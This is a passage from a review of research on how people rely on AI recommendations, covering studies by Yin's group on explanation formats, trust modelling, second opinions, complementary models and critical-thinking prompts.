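On word puzzles, diagrams helped only with hard questions, where people followed wrong explanations 20 percentage points less often. Wang and colleagues call this better calibration, which is a little generous because appropriate reliance across all cases did not rise significantly, even on the hard questions (p = 0.064).

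Fok and Weld's argument fits these results better than the 2021 ones. A word puzzle contains everything a person needs to check each step. The researchers examined explanations for wrong answers and found that the most common fault in those for word puzzles was a false conclusion drawn from sound evidence. A diagram of how the statements connect can make that fault easier to see. The explanations for picture puzzles were more likely to contain false statements about the shapes. To catch those, people had to compare the boxes with the picture, and the diagram did not help them do so. Participants asked for colours and highlights in the picture itself.

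Wang and colleagues suggest that the diagrams gave people a false sense of understanding on the picture puzzles and made flawed reasoning more believable. People did spend less time on each question with a diagram than with text (28 seconds against 37). But they did not follow wrong explanations significantly more often. The clearest change was that they rejected more correct ones, which confusion would explain better than misplaced belief.

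For both kinds of puzzle, people preferred the format that worked less well for them, so choosing a format by user satisfaction would lead to the worse choice. With diagrams, they were less satisfied on the word puzzles and more satisfied on the picture puzzles, where they also found the explanations more helpful and engaging. One participant who solved word puzzles said the logic was hard to follow once the AI had made a mistake, and stopped trusting it to give a correct answer.

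Wang and colleagues also measured need for cognition, or how much someone tends to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Diagrams reduced over-reliance more among people who scored higher, but also made these people more likely to reject correct explanations.

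## 2023 to 2026: predicting reliance and redesigning AI assistance

Users who are given an AI's accuracy figures and explanations must still work out when to follow it. Yin's group has also built mathematical models that predict when people will follow its advice, and tested new forms of assistance meant to improve their choices.

### Trust as a hidden state

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, treat trust as a state that is not directly observable, changes with experience, and affects how likely a person is to follow the AI's next recommendation. They use a hidden Markov model, in which a person moves between a few of these hidden states and each produces observable behaviour, in this case whether the person's final decision matches the AI's.

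The model has three parts:

- **Initial trust:** a person's starting state depends on their background, such as age, education and familiarity with AI, and on the first case.
- **Trust dynamics:** before each new case, the person may move to another state. The chance of each move depends on the current state, the new case, the stakes, and how the previous decision turned out.
- **Decision:** the probability of following the AI depends on the state, the case, the stakes and the previous outcome.

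Li and colleagues tried two to six states and found that three gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. They labelled these low, medium and high trust according to how often people in each state followed the AI. They inferred trust from this behaviour and never asked participants to rate it.

To fit the model, they had 245 crowd workers judge whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right on 15 cases, and participants learned the correct answer after each one. Participants earned 10 points for a correct decision and lost points for a wrong one, with some losing 5 and others 20.

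The researchers' hidden Markov model predicted the decisions of new participants better than the five alternatives they tested. Three of these were general-purpose prediction methods. The fourth, adapted from a model that Yin and two colleagues published in 2022, was based on the assumption that people weigh the expected gains and losses of following the AI, given its recent accuracy. The fifth also tracked trust, but updated it by a fixed formula. It sometimes did as well as the hidden Markov model at predicting what share of the group would follow the AI, but it was significantly worse at predicting individuals' decisions.

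The fitted model also shows how feedback changes trust. The table gives the percentage-point difference in the chance of losing or gaining trust when the AI's last recommendation was right rather than wrong.

| Trust before | Followed the AI: losing trust | Followed the AI: gaining trust | Rejected the AI: losing trust | Rejected the AI: gaining trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | – | −19 | – | +12 |
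| Medium | −12 | −1 | −9 | −9 |
| High | −15 | – | −1 | – |

Correct advice from the AI did more to preserve high trust than to raise low trust. People with high trust who followed the AI were 15 points less likely to lose trust if it had been right than if it had been wrong. Among people with low trust, correct advice made gaining trust more likely only for those who had rejected it. Oddly, those who had followed the AI were less likely to gain trust if it had been right than if it had been wrong, but people with low trust rarely follow the AI, so this estimate may rest on few decisions. Higher stakes made trust slightly more stable.

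Li and colleagues present the hidden Markov model as an alternative to the view that people decide whether to follow an AI by weighing costs and benefits. Its better predictions don't show which view is right, because the cost-benefit model used only the AI's past accuracy and the stakes, while the hidden Markov model also used people's backgrounds and the details of each case. The hidden Markov model may not work where people don't quickly learn whether the AI was right.

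### Second opinions

People who get no feedback need another way to notice an AI's mistakes, such as asking someone else. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested this in three preregistered experiments. Participants decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15. They saw the AI's answer immediately, before making their own decision.

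In the first experiment (428 people), some participants also saw another crowd worker's judgment of each review. These workers had judged the reviews earlier, without seeing the AI's answers. The researchers chose workers who agreed with the AI on about 77, 50 or 30 percent of the reviews.

Second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance in all three groups. With the peers who agreed with the AI most, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, over 100 reviews people would reject three more of its 25 mistakes and four or five more of its 75 correct answers. Accuracy did not change significantly. If the two effects were the same size with other AIs, second opinions would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time.

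People followed the AI less when the peer disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right, and they didn't follow it more when the peer agreed. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have used disagreement as a quick guide to the AI's quality instead of working out who was right about the review.

In the second experiment (516 people), the researchers told some participants that the second opinions came from another AI, although they were the same human judgments. The stated source did not significantly affect reliance. In two of the four groups that saw second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than in the control group. A real second AI might have different effects, because it could make mistakes on different reviews.

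In the third experiment (336 people), participants saw a second opinion only if they clicked a button. Just over a third of those who had the button ever used it. Among everyone who had the button, under-reliance still rose, and the fall in over-reliance was no longer significant.

The results were better for the 31 people who asked peers at least once and whose peers mostly agreed with the AI. They accepted 47 percent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 61 percent for similar people in the control group, and their under-reliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent, but this difference could be due to chance. Among the 44 people who asked peers who mostly disagreed with the AI, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose.

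This is the most encouraging result of the three experiments, but it has the weakest support because participants chose whether to ask, so the comparison was not randomized. The researchers matched them with control participants of similar age, education and programming knowledge, among other things, but people who ask may already be more doubtful of the AI. They also showed little skill in choosing when to ask. The 31 people requested an opinion on 51 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong and 47 percent of those where it was right.

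### One model that agrees and one that corrects

Second opinions leave the AI as it is. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, instead ask what kind of AI would lead to the best decisions, given how people respond to it. They build on the earlier finding that people judge a model by whether it agrees with them when they feel sure, and turn it into a simple rule:

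- On cases where people are confident, they keep their own answer.
- On cases where they are unsure, they follow the AI with probability *r* and otherwise keep their own answer.
- *r* is one minus the share of confident cases on which the AI disagrees with them.

Amin and colleagues call *r* both "trust" and "reliance". On the unsure cases, the rule gives

accuracy = *r* × AI's accuracy + (1 − *r*) × person's accuracy

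Suppose a person decides 200 cases. They are confident about 100 of them and get 80 percent of those right. They are unsure about the other 100 and get 60 percent right. The table compares two AIs that could advise this person.

| | AI that agrees more often | AI that is more accurate on unsure cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on confident cases (*r*) | 80% | 60% |
| AI's accuracy on unsure cases | 90% | 95% |
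| Confident cases decided correctly | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Correct after following the AI | 72 of 80 | 57 of 60 |
| Correct after keeping their own answer | 12 of 20 | 24 of 40 |
| Total correct | 164 of 200 (82%) | 161 of 200 (80.5%) |

The second AI gives better advice when the person needs it, but the person ignores that advice more often, so the team does worse. The better an AI is on cases where the person is unsure, the more the team's performance suffers each time the person ignores its recommendation.

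Amin and colleagues argue that two goals for a single AI conflict, agreeing with people where they are confident and being highly accurate where they are not. They illustrate this with simulated college admissions. The committee is confident about privileged applicants, whose test scores predict success best, and unsure about underprivileged ones, whose school grades predict it best. A formula that weighs scores and grades the same way for everyone can't be the best fit for both groups.

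They prove that this compromise gets steadily worse for logistic regression, a simple type of model that adds up weighted features. As the model approaches the best possible agreement with people, each further gain in agreement reduces accuracy on the unsure cases by a larger amount, provided the two aims still conflict. A more flexible model that could tell the two groups of applicants apart might achieve both aims.

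To address this, they train two models. One learns to reproduce people's answers on cases where people are confident, and the other learns to answer correctly on cases where people are unsure. For each case, the system shows the answer of whichever model is more confident, so it works without measuring the person's confidence.

The researchers tested this on photographs of everyday objects, which people usually recognize, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. People alone were right 65.1 percent of the time. Accuracy was 69.1 percent with a standard AI, 70.9 percent with a single model trained to improve the team's decisions, and 75.1 percent with the two-model system. The two-model system's gain over the standard AI was 6 percentage points, which Amin and colleagues describe in relative terms as up to 9 percent.

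The researchers ran this test as a simulation, so no one received advice. They used 4,644 human judgments of 500 images to simulate people's answers and confidence, and assumed that these simulated people followed the rule. The test therefore shows that the system helps if people behave this way, but not that they do.

Earlier evidence suggests that the rule exaggerates the effect of agreement. In 2021, Lu and Yin found a difference in switch fraction of at most about 25 percentage points, while the rule would predict at least 35. The rule also doesn't account for whether people have seen the AI's score, though Lu and Yin found no significant effect of agreement among those who had.

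Some of the gain may also come from better advice rather than greater reliance. By itself, the standard AI was right on 69.9 percent of the images, and the two-model system was right on 82.6 percent. The researchers had stopped training each model early to leave room for people to contribute. But always following the two-model system would have beaten the simulated team by more than 7 points, so the team did not achieve complementarity.

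A more basic objection is that the rule leaves people's confident mistakes uncorrected. In the example, the person makes 20 such mistakes, and neither AI corrects any of them, because the rule assumes that confident people never change their minds. Under this rule, an AI can even score higher by repeating their mistakes. An AI that was right on every confident case would have an *r* of 0.8, while one that copied all 20 errors would have an *r* of 1. If both were 90 percent accurate on the unsure cases, the total would be 164 with the first AI and 170 with the second. But real people may sometimes reconsider when an AI contradicts them, and an AI trained to agree gives them no reason to.

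### Questions instead of answers

Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, tested AI-Assisted Critical Thinking, an approach in which a system challenges people's reasoning while never revealing its own answer. People start with their own answer, as Yin advised in 2019, but they also have to give reasons for it.

Suppose Dana has to predict whether a house sold for less than $100,000, between $100,000 and $200,000, or more than $200,000. She chooses the highest category, selects two features as her reasons, the large living area and the average kitchen, and says how confident she is. The AI then estimates the probability of her answer from those two features alone, by averaging its predictions over many possible values for the house's other features, and arrives at 50 percent. Next, it adds or removes one feature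 at a time and checks whether the estimate changes by more than 4 percentage points. The conversation has up to four stages, and the system skips any that don't apply.

| Stage | What the AI calculates | What Dana sees |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Without the living area, the estimate would fall to 30% | A message that the living area supports her answer |
| Missing evidence | With the house's age of 80 years, it would fall to 35% | A question about how the age would change her confidence |
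| Unreliable evidence | Without the average kitchen, it would rise to 58% | A question about how dropping the kitchen would change her confidence |
| Conflict | Age and kitchen alone make the middle category 60% likely | A question about how confident she would be in the middle category, given only those two facts |

In the last three stages, Dana answers the question before she sees the AI's estimate. The system then shows how often past sales with the same features fell into the relevant category. At the end of each stage, she can change her answer, reasons and confidence.

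The experiment had 402 participants, who each judged 20 houses. One group worked alone. The other three had AI help on ten of the houses, and the AI was right on eight of those ten. The first of these three got a recommendation with a conventional explanation and a confidence score, the second saw evidence for and against each price category without a recommendation, and the third used the critical-thinking system.

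Over-reliance was lower with the critical-thinking system than with direct recommendations (54 percent versus 67 percent), but under-reliance was higher (28 percent versus 20 percent). As with second opinions, the increase in under-reliance mattered more because the AI was usually right. Over 100 such houses, people using the critical-thinking system would repeat two or three fewer of the AI's mistakes but miss about six more of its correct answers. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these two groups, but only the participants who saw recommendations or evidence were significantly more accurate than those who worked alone.

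The fall in over-reliance is also hard to interpret. Users of the critical-thinking system never saw the AI's answer, so "over-reliance" means that they happened to choose the same wrong category as the AI. People will match an answer less often if they haven't seen it. Tian and colleagues left out the people who worked alone from this comparison, so it's unclear whether the questions prevented mistakes or hiding the answer was enough.

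The benefit was also uneven. Over-reliance fell significantly only among people who knew more about real estate, were very familiar with AI, or had at least a bachelor's degree. On a measure that gives each price category equal weight, users of the critical-thinking system who were very familiar with AI did better than similarly familiar people who worked alone, largely because those working alone did unusually badly. Tian and colleagues compared many outcomes across five personal characteristics, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

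Users also found the questions more mentally demanding, rating them 3.9 out of 5, against 3.3 for direct recommendations. Of the 102 who gave a valid preference, 75 preferred direct recommendations and 22 the questions. Some liked having to think for themselves first, while others found the information confusing or said it made them doubt their answers. Tian and colleagues suggest a lighter version that raises only the most serious problem with a person's reasoning and lets them skip the rest.
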